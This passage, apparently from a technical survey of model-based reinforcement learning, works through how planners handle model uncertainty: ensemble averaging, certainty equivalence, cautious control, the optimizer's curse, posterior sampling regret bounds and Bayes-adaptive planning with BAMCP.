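The method has so far worked on small problems. The pendulum needed 128 bumps and the cart-pole 256, and the number needed for a good fit rises steeply with the number of state variables. Sharma and Precup compute MoCA's targets only for state–action pairs that the agent has visited, because a planner with an exact formula can still exploit a wrong model, and without sampling noise any false optimism appears as a steady bias.

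MoCA also shares TS1's weakness. Each backup merges the ensemble again, using a next-state value that was itself computed from earlier merges, so the value function describes a world whose dynamics are redrawn at every step. In the drift example, it would predict a spread of 3.2 after ten steps. The formula removes the sampling error from the average but still computes the return of the averaged model instead of the average of the models' returns.

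## What averaging does in problems that can be solved exactly

PILCO, PETS and MoCA all approximate the average over models, so a good or bad result from any of them may be due to the approximation. With one state variable and one action, the exact average takes only a few lines of algebra. Problems this small show when averaging changes the chosen action and how much the change helps.

### A motor of unknown strength

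A cart is at position $x$ and should be at 0 one step later. A push $u$ moves it by $bu$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor:

$$x'=x+bu+w .$$

The noise $w$ has mean zero. The data so far give $b$ a mean of 1 and a variance of $v$, and the cost is the squared final position. Averaging over $b$ and $w$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x')^2\big]=(x+u)^2+v\,u^2+\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

The first term is the squared miss for a motor of strength exactly 1. The second grows with the push, because a harder push through a motor of unknown strength makes the final position less certain. The third is the same for every push. Setting the derivative, $2(x+u)+2vu$, to zero gives

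$$u=-\frac{x}{1+v}.$$

A certainty-equivalent planner assumes $b=1$ and pushes by $-x$. If the cart starts at 1 and we leave out the noise, this planner's expected cost is $v$, while the averaging planner's is $v/(1+v)$.

| Variance $v$ | Certainty-equivalent cost | Push with averaging | Cost with averaging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −0.33 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.67 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
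| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.0476 | 0.0024 |

The saving is $v^2/(1+v)$. The variance usually falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ observations, so the saving eventually falls as $1/N^2$. Reducing $v$ from $0.5$ to $0.05$ takes about ten times as much data and makes the saving 70 times smaller. Averaging therefore helps substantially here only while the uncertainty about $b$ is comparable to $b$ itself.

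An ensemble of five models gives the same answer if they estimate the strength as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which have mean 1 and variance 0.5. A push of −1 leaves the cart at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, with an average squared distance of 0.5. A push of −2/3 leaves it at 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 or −0.33, and the average falls to 0.33. A planner that uses only the ensemble's mean prediction pushes by −1, so it gains nothing from having five models. A worst-case planner rates all pushes between −1 and 0 equally, because the highest predicted cost for each is 1, from the model with strength 0.

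Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general formula. Suppose $b$ has mean $\mu$, the current position carries over with a factor $a$, and each unit of squared push costs $U$. The best push is then

$$u=-\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2+v}.$$

The variance $v$ enters in the same way as the penalty $U$ on pushing, so the averaging planner acts as if that penalty were larger. If the penalty is already large, the extra caution should make little difference.

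The simulations in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) fit this. They compared controllers on a two-step problem with an unknown gain, the counterpart of the motor's strength, and averaged the cost over 10,000 runs. The gain had a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so even its sign was uncertain. With a weight of 0.2 on effort, the certainty-equivalent controller made a first push of 5.30 and had an average cost of 17.18. A controller that averaged over the gain pushed about half as hard, at 2.69, and had an average cost of 12.53, which is 27% lower. With a weight of 1 on effort, averaging reduced the cost by only 5%. Averaging did at least as well as certainty equivalence in all seven cases, although most had a very uncertain gain and none ran for more than two steps.

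### Uncertainty that does not call for caution

Suppose instead that the motor is perfectly known but an unknown slope moves the cart by an extra $c$, with mean $m$ and variance $v$:

$$x'=x+u+c+w,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(x')^2\big]=(x+u+m)^2+v+\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

The best push is $-(x+m)$ for any $v$. The uncertainty raises the expected cost, but no action can reduce that increase, so averaging and certainty equivalence give the same plan.

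Economists reached both results by studying how a government should steer an economy. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* credits Simon (1956) and Theil (1958) with the principle that a policymaker can ignore uncertainty about outside disturbances. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy changes when the response to the policy itself is uncertain. The Banque de France illustrates his result with a comparison from Jerome Powell, who as chair of the US Federal Reserve advised starting with a smaller dose of a medicine when its potency is uncertain.

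Uncertainty can also call for a stronger action. Let $x'=ax+u+w$, with a new $a$ at every step that has mean 1 and variance $v$, and let the cost be the sum of squared positions and squared pushes over two steps. Working backwards from the second step gives a first push of

$$u_0=-\frac{1.5+v}{2.5+v}\,x_0 .$$

With $v=0$ the push is $-0.6x_0$, and with $v=0.5$ it is $-0.67x_0$. The push is stronger in the second case because the unknown factor multiplies the distance that remains after the first step, and leaving less distance reduces the factor's effect. The right adjustment therefore depends on whether the uncertain quantity multiplies the action or the state.

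### When caution stops the learning

Control engineers call the averaged law for an uncertain gain *cautious control*. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, works through the cart problem as an integrator with unknown gain and notes that the cautious law and the certainty-equivalent law coincide once the estimate is accurate. While the estimate is poor, caution has a side effect that the one-step calculation leaves out, because a gentle push also reveals less about the motor. If the noise has variance $q$, then observing the result of a push $u$ changes the variance of $b$ from $v$ to

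$$v_{\text{new}}=\frac{v\,q}{q+u^2v}.$$

Take $x=1$, $q=1$ and $v=10$. The cautious push is −1/11, and it lowers the variance only to 9.2. The certainty-equivalent push of −1 lowers it to 0.9, but its expected cost for that step is 10, compared with 0.9 for the cautious push. As $v$ grows further, both the cautious push and the information it yields shrink towards zero. This is the *turn-off* problem, in which uncertainty makes the controller act too weakly to reduce that uncertainty much. *Problems of Identification and Control* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1971) treats estimation and control together, and *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is a separate report on this failure.

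In one of Bar-Shalom and Tse's cases, the gain had a mean of exactly zero, and the certainty-equivalent and averaging controllers both did nothing, at a cost of 24.10. The best possible controller, which also accounted for the value of learning while acting, opened with a push of 1.67 and reduced the cost to 17.60. In the earlier case with an effort penalty of 0.2, the best controller's cost was 12.50, almost the same as the averaging controller's 12.53. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the averaging controller's good results to the short horizon and to what it learned by accident from pushes it made for other reasons. Plain averaging can thus be nearly optimal when ordinary actions happen to be informative, but poor when they aren't.

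Turn-off is more likely when the motor's strength changes over time, because the variance grows again whenever the pushes are too weak to reveal the change. The Technical University of Denmark's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (DTU Compute, 2025) recommend cautious control for constant or nearly constant parameters and call it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. Klenske and Hennig note that certainty equivalence often overshoots badly after a change, because the controller acts with full force on an outdated estimate.

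### How far a search overrates its best plan

So far the planner has chosen one number, and calculus has given the exact optimum. A real planner compares many candidate plans, and the predicted returns all contain errors. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true return of 0, and a model's prediction for each has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 1. The largest of the 1,000 errors is 3.24 on average, so the plan that looks best has a predicted return of about 3.2 even though its true return is 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

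Averaging $M$ models shrinks the errors before the planner picks a winner. If the models' errors on the same plan have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the averaged error is

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}} .$$

With five models and independent errors this is 0.45, and with $\rho=0.8$ it is 0.92. The best-looking plan's expected overestimate falls by the same factor:

| Plans compared | One model | Five models, independent errors | Five models, correlation 0.8 |
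|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 3.53 |

Correlation matters far more than the number of models. At $\rho=0.8$, even averaging infinitely many models would only reduce the overestimate for 1,000 plans to 2.90. The value 0.8 is illustrative, but some correlation is unavoidable because ensemble members usually share an architecture and much of their data. Where none of them has data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

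*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to planners that predict from camera images. The overestimate among $L$ nearly tied plans grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the errors. Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that the models don't share. In a simulated pushing task, planning with three models and a disagreement penalty succeeded in 92.0% of trials, compared with 89.6% for one model and 89.3% for one model with three times as many samples.

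An overestimate alone doesn't reduce the real return when all the plans are equally good. To find the loss in real return, suppose the plans' true returns also vary, with variance 1. The best of 1,000 plans then has a true return of 3.24 on average. A planner whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ picks a plan with an average true return of $3.24/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. This average is 2.29 with one model, 2.96 with five independent models and 2.39 with five models at correlation 0.8. Averaging five models therefore recovers about 70% of the single model's loss if they are independent, but only about 10% if their correlation is 0.8.

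The overestimate is smaller when plans clearly differ in value. In Smith and Winkler's smallest example, with three options and unit errors, the expected overestimate is 0.85 when the options are equally good. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.21 when they are two units apart, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction. Their original figures for unequal options were too low because of a simulation error. A search procedure such as the cross-entropy method reduces the differences between candidate plans, because each round concentrates the candidates among plans with similar scores.

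The calculation is also pessimistic because it assumes that the plans' errors are independent. Similar plans pass through similar states, so their errors are similar, and 1,000 candidates may behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. An error that raises every plan's predicted return by the same amount doesn't affect the choice. Lu and colleagues found that such constant shifts made up 35% to 83% of the variance of the cost errors in the models they started from. They also proved that, measured by the model's own cost function, the chosen plan is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the largest error that remains after the most favourable shift and rescaling of the predictions.

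Smith and Winkler use another correction, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical of all the options, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes. When true returns and errors both have variance 1, this halves every prediction. The best-looking plan's estimate drops from 4.58 to 2.29, which is the plan's average true return. Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, so the choice of plan can change only if some plans have larger errors than others. For example, a prediction of 4 with error variance 3 shrinks to 1, while a prediction of 2 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, so the second plan is chosen. Averaging the ensemble's returns leaves out this correction, and a disagreement penalty is a rough substitute for it.

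Limiting the search is another remedy. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a bound on the loss that includes the largest gap between true and predicted value over all the policies the planner may consider. Removing policies from this set can't increase the largest gap, but it may exclude the best policy. In simulated robot tasks, *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found that a harder search lowered the true return on all but one task when a learned function scored the plans, but maintained or improved it on all but one when the scoring was perfect. The errors there were in the learned reward rather than the dynamics, but the selection effect is the same.

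### Linear-quadratic control

In one important class of problems, planning with a single estimate is provably good once there are enough data. *Linear-quadratic control* extends the cart example to many dimensions and an unlimited number of steps. The dynamics are

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t ,$$

and the cost is the long-run average of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. If $A$ and $B$ are known, the best controller is a fixed matrix $K$ with $u_t=Kx_t$, and standard methods compute it exactly. The certainty-equivalent controller uses the same computation with estimates of $A$ and $B$. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if each estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then

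$$\text{cost}-\text{optimal cost}\;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

An error of size $\varepsilon$ in the model shifts $K$ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Because the cost is flat at its minimum, a small shift away from the best $K$ raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the shift. Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so the excess cost shrinks as $1/N$.

The cart shows the same effect. If the motor's true strength is $1+e$, the certainty-equivalent push from $x=1$ leaves the cart at $-e$, for a cost of $e^2$, which averages $v$. The averaging planner's average cost is $v/(1+v)=v-v^2+\dots$, so the two costs have the same leading term. Averaging saves only about $v^2$, which soon becomes negligible as data accumulate.

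The theorem has several conditions:

- The true dynamics are linear, and the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The cost matrices $Q$ and $R$ are known and positive definite, so every deviation and every push costs something.
- The system is controllable, which means that some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other.
- The error $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the bound below the noise variance.

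The last condition is the most restrictive when data are scarce. The constant $C$ depends on the system and can be enormous, since it includes the fifteenth power of a quantity based on the sizes of the system's matrices. Mania and colleagues also show that no single error tolerance works for every system. If actions have a tiny effect in the true system and the estimate puts that effect at zero, the estimated system may be impossible to stabilise, in which case the certainty-equivalent controller doesn't exist. They compare their guarantee with one for a robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which allows for model error. The robust controller's guaranteed excess cost shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the guarantee holds for larger errors.

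In robotics, designing one controller to do well on average over many simulated versions of a system is called *domain randomization*. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a suitable spread of models around the estimate, domain randomization matches certainty equivalence's $1/N$ rate and, up to a constant factor, the way its leading term depends on the system. So with plenty of data, averaging does little better or worse than certainty equivalence.

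In experiments by Fujinami and colleagues on a linear system with three state variables, repeated 500 times at random, averaging and worst-case design both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Averaging then improved faster than worst-case design as data accumulated. Averaging also beat certainty equivalence on a pendulum, a nonlinear system, when data were scarce. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't prove this advantage. Their theorem for averaging requires more data than the corresponding theorem for certainty equivalence, but both theorems give sufficient amounts, which may be far more than necessary.

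In one of their examples, a small error is disastrous even in a linear system. The true dynamics are $x'=1.05x+u+w$, control effort is heavily penalised, and the model estimates the coefficient 1.05 as 1.01. The certainty-equivalent controller applies $u=-0.0424x$. In the model this shrinks the state by about 3% per step, but the true state grows by 0.8% per step, doubling roughly every 90 steps, and the long-run cost is infinite. An averaging planner avoids this if 1.05 is among its candidate values, because one infinite cost makes the average infinite. It must therefore stabilise every candidate that has any weight, as a worst-case planner would. Over a finite horizon, failing to stabilise a candidate has a large but finite cost, so the weights matter again.

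### Contacts and cliffs

The $\varepsilon^2$ result relies on smoothness and has been extended to smooth nonlinear systems, but contact with an object can break that smoothness. Suppose a gripper must close within 0.5 of an object that is equally likely to be at position 0 or 2. A planner that uses the mean estimate closes the gripper at 1 and misses in both cases. A planner that averages the success rate over the two positions chooses 0 or 2 and succeeds half the time. If the two positions were only 0.2 apart, closing at the mean estimate would always work, and averaging the success rate would gain nothing.

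A cliff is worse for certainty equivalence, because more data don't help. A cart earns the distance it drives but loses 10 if it passes an edge at position 1. It stops at $u+e$, where $e$ is an unknown offset with a Gaussian posterior of mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The certainty-equivalent planner aims for the edge itself and goes over half the time, for an expected loss of 5 however small $s$ is. An averaging planner stops short by a margin $m$ that minimises

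$$m+10\,\Phi(-m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $s=0.1$ the best margin is 0.27, and the expected loss, including the distance given up, is 0.30. For $s=0.01$ the margin is 0.035 and the loss is 0.037. The offset is additive, the kind of uncertainty that made no difference with a quadratic cost, yet here it changes the plan at every level of precision.

An ensemble of five gives only part of this benefit. Suppose its members are five independent draws of $e$ from the posterior, without added noise. Going over the edge in even one member adds $10/5=2$ to the average loss, so the planner stops just short of the edge in the most pessimistic member. The true offset and the five draws are equally likely to fall in any order, so the true offset exceeds all five draws, and the plan goes over the edge, one time in six. For $s=0.1$ the expected loss is about 1.8,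 well below 5 but six times the loss with the full posterior. More data would shrink the margin but leave the one-in-six risk unchanged. With $M$ members the risk is $1/(M+1)$, so bringing it below 1% would take 100 members.

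## Theory of posterior sampling and Bayes-adaptive planning

Averaging over models finds a good plan for the data already collected, but it ignores the data that the plan will produce, which is why the cautious controller ran into turn-off. An agent that acts many times can do better by taking its learning into account. In posterior sampling, the agent acts on a randomly drawn model, so it eventually tries every plausible model. In Bayes-adaptive planning, it predicts what each action would reveal and includes the benefit of that information in the action's value.

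### Posterior sampling step by step

Strens proposed the algorithm in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave it a performance guarantee and the name PSRL, for "posterior sampling for reinforcement learning". The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, each with a fresh start, and begins with a prior over models of the dynamics and rewards. In every episode it does the following:

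1. Update the posterior with everything recorded so far.
2. Draw one complete model from the posterior.
3. Compute the best policy for that model.
4. Follow this policy for the whole episode and record what happens.

With finitely many states, the posterior can be stored as little more than a table of counts. Suppose an action has moved the agent left three times and right once, and the prior counts as one extra observation of each. The posterior for the probability of moving left then has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. After 300 moves to the left and 100 to the right, the standard deviation falls to 0.02. Early draws from the posterior therefore differ a lot and make the agent try different things, while later draws are nearly identical.

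The agent keeps its model for a whole episode so that it doesn't keep changing direction. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) gives an example in which the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end, but doesn't know which end. If it draws a new model at every step, it moves left or right at random. With ten steps to either end, it then takes 100 steps on average to reach one, instead of ten. The TS1 particles made the same random walk in the drift example.

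### Regret and its bound

*Regret* measures how much less the agent has earned than the best policy would have. Write $M^*$ for the true model, $\pi^*$ for its best policy, $\pi_k$ for the policy in episode $k$, and $V_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ over one episode in model $M$. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{\lceil T/H\rceil}\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=V_{M^*}(\pi^*)-V_{M^*}(\pi_k).$$

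Osband and colleagues proved that for PSRL

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]=O\!\left(HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $T$ the total number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $O$ omits a constant factor. The expectation is over both the prior and chance events, so the bound applies to the average problem drawn from the prior, not the worst one. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound grows as $\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound on the average loss per step.

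The bound describes the rate of learning much better than the size of the regret. Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left always works and earns a little at the left end, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger reward. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL's regret was 69. With the constant from the proof, the bound for this problem is about 318,000, although regret can't exceed the number of steps. The bound falls below the number of steps only after about 16 million steps.

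### Why the regret stays small

Regret refers to the best policy in the true model, which the agent doesn't know. The proof avoids this difficulty with one observation. If the prior correctly describes how likely each model was to be the true one, then given the data, the true model $M^*$ and the sampled model $M_k$ have the same distribution, namely the posterior. The best achievable return therefore has the same expected value in both:

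$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M^*}(\pi^*)\mid\text{data}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}(\pi_k)\mid\text{data}\big].$$

Substituting this into the definition of regret gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k\mid\text{data}]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}(\pi_k)-V_{M^*}(\pi_k)\mid\text{data}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the predicted and actual return of the policy the agent runs. Expected regret is small when this gap is small. If the gap is large, the agent has visited states where its sampled model was wrong and collected new data there.

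The rest of the proof adds up these prediction errors. After $n$ visits to a state–action pair, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is roughly $\sqrt{S/n}$. The sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over $N$ visits is at most $2\sqrt N$, and for $T$ visits spread over $SA$ pairs the total is at most $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt S$ and $H$, the largest loss of reward that one wrong transition can cause in an episode, gives $HS\sqrt{AT}$ up to a constant. The logarithm appears because all the estimates must be accurate at once.

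This argument doesn't work for certainty-equivalent planning, which uses a single best estimate of the dynamics. That estimate may predict the return of the chosen plan perfectly but underestimate the return of a better plan that the agent never tries. Regret then keeps growing even though the gap between predicted and actual return is zero.

### A guarantee about many episodes, not about one plan

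Posterior sampling computes each plan as if a single sampled model were correct, so the guarantee does not cover the safety of any particular plan. In the earlier table of three plans and three equally likely models, plan A returns 10, 10 and −20, plan B always returns 4, and plan C returns 9, 9 and −3. The sampled plans have an average predicted return of 8 but an average actual return of 1.33, so the expected regret in the first episode is 6.67.

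Suppose the agent repeats the choice many times and observes only the returns, which have no noise. Plan B reveals nothing, because its return is the same in every model, while one run of plan A shows whether model 3 is true.

- If model 1 or 2 is true, the agent runs plan B half a time on average before it first tries plan A. Each run of B costs 6, for an expected total of 3.
- If model 3 is true, the agent runs plan A exactly once and earns −20 where B would have earned 4, for a total regret of 24.

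Averaged over the three models, the total regret is 10 no matter how many episodes follow, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. An averaging planner does better here, with a total regret of 3, because it runs plan C and learns from the return whether model 3 is true. A worst-case planner always runs plan B and loses 6 per episode if model 1 or 2 is true.

When model 3 is true, posterior sampling is certain to lose 20 once. Under the theorem, this is only a temporary loss during learning, because the theorem assumes bounded rewards and a fresh start after every episode. A robot that breaks in the losing episode has no later episodes in which to use what it learned. Guez and colleagues give a one-step version in which a risky action earns 1 with some probability and otherwise loses a large amount. If the probability is 0.9 and the loss is 100, sampling one model and acting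 as if it were true earns −8.2 on average, while declining the gamble earns 0. The average loss grows without limit as the potential loss increases.

### Comparison with optimism

Most earlier algorithms with regret guarantees rely on *optimism*. The agent considers all models statistically compatible with the data, finds the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted return, and follows that policy. This deliberately exploits the model, but if the actual return is lower than predicted, the new data rule that model out.

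In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) prove that if the standard argument gives an optimistic algorithm a regret bound of $f$, then PSRL's expected regret under the prior is at most $2f+2$. They also improve the 2013 bound to $\tilde O(H\sqrt{SAT})$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With 100 states, the new bound is ten times smaller.

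Practical optimistic algorithms usually set a separate range of plausible values for each state and action, then take the most favourable value in every range. Suppose the return depends equally on 100 states, each with an independent error of about 1. The average of these errors is about 0.1, but taking the top of every range overstates the return by 1. A sampled model is too high in some states and too low in others, so its errors mostly cancel. An optimistic algorithm could avoid this overestimate by considering all the states jointly, but Osband and Van Roy argue that this would probably be computationally intractable.

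In experiments on RiverSwim, PSRL had a regret of 69, while the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 had a regret of 1,260. PSRL also had lower regret on random problems with ten states and five actions, but Osband and colleagues drew these problems from PSRL's own prior, which favoured it. The RiverSwim result is more convincing because that problem did not come from the prior.

### A bound for the worst case

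An algorithm can have low regret on average over the prior and still do badly on a rare problem. Agrawal and Jia (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, bound the regret for every problem of a certain class. There are no episodes, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The *diameter* $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy. With high probability, the regret is at most

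$$\tilde O\!\left(DS\sqrt{AT}\right).$$

An earlier version of the work, Agrawal and Jia's *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), stated the smaller regret bound $\tilde O(D\sqrt{SAT})$ for $T\ge S^5A$. The journal version has the larger bound, which is of the same order as UCRL2's. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{DSAT}$, so the journal version's bound exceeds this limit by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$.

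The bound applies to a modified version of PSRL. Plain PSRL samples one model, whereas this version widens the posterior, samples on the order of $S$ sets of transition probabilities for each state–action pair, and lets the planner choose the most favourable one. Agrawal and Jia leave open whether the extra samples are necessary or only make the proof easier. If one mistake can permanently damage a machine, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

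### Continuous control

A robot arm has infinitely many states, so a bound that grows with $S$ is useless for it. Fan and Ming (2021), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling*, replace the number of states with $d$, the number of state variables plus action variables. Their bound on PSRL's expected regret is

$$\tilde O\!\left(H^{3/2}d\sqrt T\right),$$

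provided that the dynamics and rewards are linear functions with Gaussian noise and that the prior is correct. The same bound holds for nonlinear systems if someone supplies features in which they become linear, with $d$ replaced by the number of features.

The practical algorithm, MPC-PSRL, learns these features as the last hidden layer of a neural network. It fits a Bayesian linear regression on the features and samples one set of regression weights per episode. It then plans using model-predictive control with the cross-entropy method, treating the sampled weights as true. The theorem doesn't fully cover this algorithm, because the features change as the network learns and the search finds only approximately optimal actions.

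In five training runs per task, MPC-PSRL learned faster than PETS on noisy versions of the cart-pole and pendulum and on two tasks with a seven-joint arm. Fan and Ming attribute the gain to a better representation of uncertainty. Their comparison can't establish this because MPC-PSRL both uses Bayesian regression instead of an ensemble and plans with one sampled model instead of averaging over several.

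### EUBRL: an averaged model with a reward for uncertainty

An agent can also plan with the averaged model and still explore, if uncertain actions earn it something extra. In the algorithm of Ma and Lee (2026), in *EUBRL*, the planner uses the posterior mean of the transition probabilities and replaces the estimated reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=(1-P_U)\,\hat r(s,a)+P_U\,\mathcal E(s,a),\qquad P_U=\frac{\mathcal E(s,a)}{\mathcal E_{\max}},$$

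where $\mathcal E$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the action and $\mathcal E_{\max}$ its largest possible value. The planner mostly seeks information where it knows little and mostly seeks reward where it knows a lot. An ordinary exploration bonus adds the uncertainty to $\hat r$, so an error of 1 in the estimated reward changes the total by 1. With EUBRL and $P_U=0.9$, the same error changes it by only 0.1. This is the reverse of a disagreement penalty, and it makes sense only if the agent can go and collect the missing data.

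Ma and Lee prove a worst-case regret bound that matches the best possible rate, up to logarithms, once $T$ is large. They tested the method on small standard problems, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps each:

| Method | Return on Chain | Return on Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| PSRL | 3,158 | 377 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

The result on Loop shows how much an averaging planner can lose without an incentive to explore. The results are weaker evidence for EUBRL's particular formula, since an older method with a variance-based bonus reached 3,465 on Chain, and its difference from EUBRL was well within the standard error. EUBRL had a clearer advantage on larger problems with sparse rewards.

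### Putting the belief into the state

PSRL and EUBRL hold the agent's belief fixed while they compute a plan, whereas Bayes-adaptive planning accounts for how the belief will change as the agent acts. Its state is a pair $(s,b)$ of the physical state $s$ and the *belief* $b$, the current probability of each model. This turns an unknown decision problem into a known but much larger one, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*.

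Suppose three models are equally likely, and they assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 to a transition that the agent then observes. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and divides by the sum of the products:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Likelihood | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Product | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.433 |
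| Posterior | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 1 |

The planner can compute this before it acts. Under its current belief, the transition has probability 0.433 and would lead to the belief in the last row. With probability 0.567 the transition does not occur, and if there is only one alternative outcome, the belief becomes 0.118, 0.353 and 0.529.

These changes can alter later decisions. With the models from the table of three plans, an averaging planner still chooses plan C when model 3 has probability 0.077. A second transition of the same kind would reduce that probability to 0.012, and the planner would switch to plan A.

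For a finite set of models, Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, write the best value with $h$ denoting the time step as

$$V_h(s,b)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,f_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s',b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent observes $s'$. The inner sum averages over the models, as an averaging planner does, but the next value depends on the updated belief.

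The update preserves the dependence between steps, which an averaged model loses. In the earlier process with an unknown survival probability, surviving one step raises the chance of surviving the next from ½ to ⅔, which gives the correct chance of surviving both, ½ × ⅔ = ⅓.

### Two pulls

A simple example with two actions, or "arms", shows the value of learning. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent has two pulls.

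If it pulls the known arm first, it learns nothing and expects 1.0 in total. The unknown arm also pays 0.5 on average at the first pull, but its result is informative. After a win, which has probability ½, the expected value of $q$ rises to ⅔ and the agent pulls the arm again. After a loss it falls to ⅓ and the agent switches to the known arm. The total is

$$0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0.5=1.083 .$$

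The extra 0.083 comes entirely from being able to switch arms after seeing the first result. With three pulls the gain doubles to 0.167. An averaging planner that ignores learning values the two arms equally at the first pull. If the known arm paid 0.52 and there were two pulls, that planner would choose the known arm both times. The Bayes-adaptive agent would still try the unknown arm first, as long as the known one paid less than 0.556.

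Posterior sampling with a new draw before each pull has an expected return of 1.021 here. It tries the unknown arm only half the time, and after a win it still goes back to the known arm a quarter of the time. If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, its expected return would be at most 1.0, because observations couldn't influence its actions. Bayes-adaptive planning would then reduce to averaging returns over the models.

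### Why nobody solves it exactly

The two-pull problem has only a handful of possible beliefs, but the number grows quickly with the number of models. With three models and probabilities in steps of one percentage point, there are 5,151 beliefs for each physical state. With ten models, there are about 4.3 trillion. For a neural network, there are infinitely many possible posteriors over the weights, and even one exact prediction requires integrating over the whole posterior.

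Arumugam and Singh show that the usual method of working backwards through time takes computation proportional to the product of the numbers of state–belief pairs, actions, states, models and time steps. They reduce this computation by using the *information horizon*, the largest number of steps the agent could need to remove all its uncertainty. After that point the belief no longer changes, and the agent can follow the best policy for the model it has identified. A long problem may therefore be easy if the first few actions reveal the true dynamics. They also propose merging similar beliefs, which reduces the computation further but gives only an approximately optimal plan. They assume that the agent has a finite list of models that includes the true one.

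### BAMCP and root sampling

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, approximate the solution with a tree search. Each node of the tree stands for a possible history of actions and observations, and therefore for a belief. Their algorithm, BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning), repeats four steps until its time for the decision runs out:

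1. Draw one model from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a path down the tree with this model. At each node, choose the action with the largest value of $Q+c\sqrt{\log N/N_a}$, where $Q$ is the action's average return so far, $N$ counts visits to the node, $N_a$ counts earlier choices of the action, and $c$ sets how much to favour rarely tried actions.
3. On reaching a new node, add it to the tree and estimate the remaining return by following a simple policy in the same model.
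4. Update the average returns along the path.

The agent then executes the action with the highest average return, observes the real outcome, and updates its posterior once.

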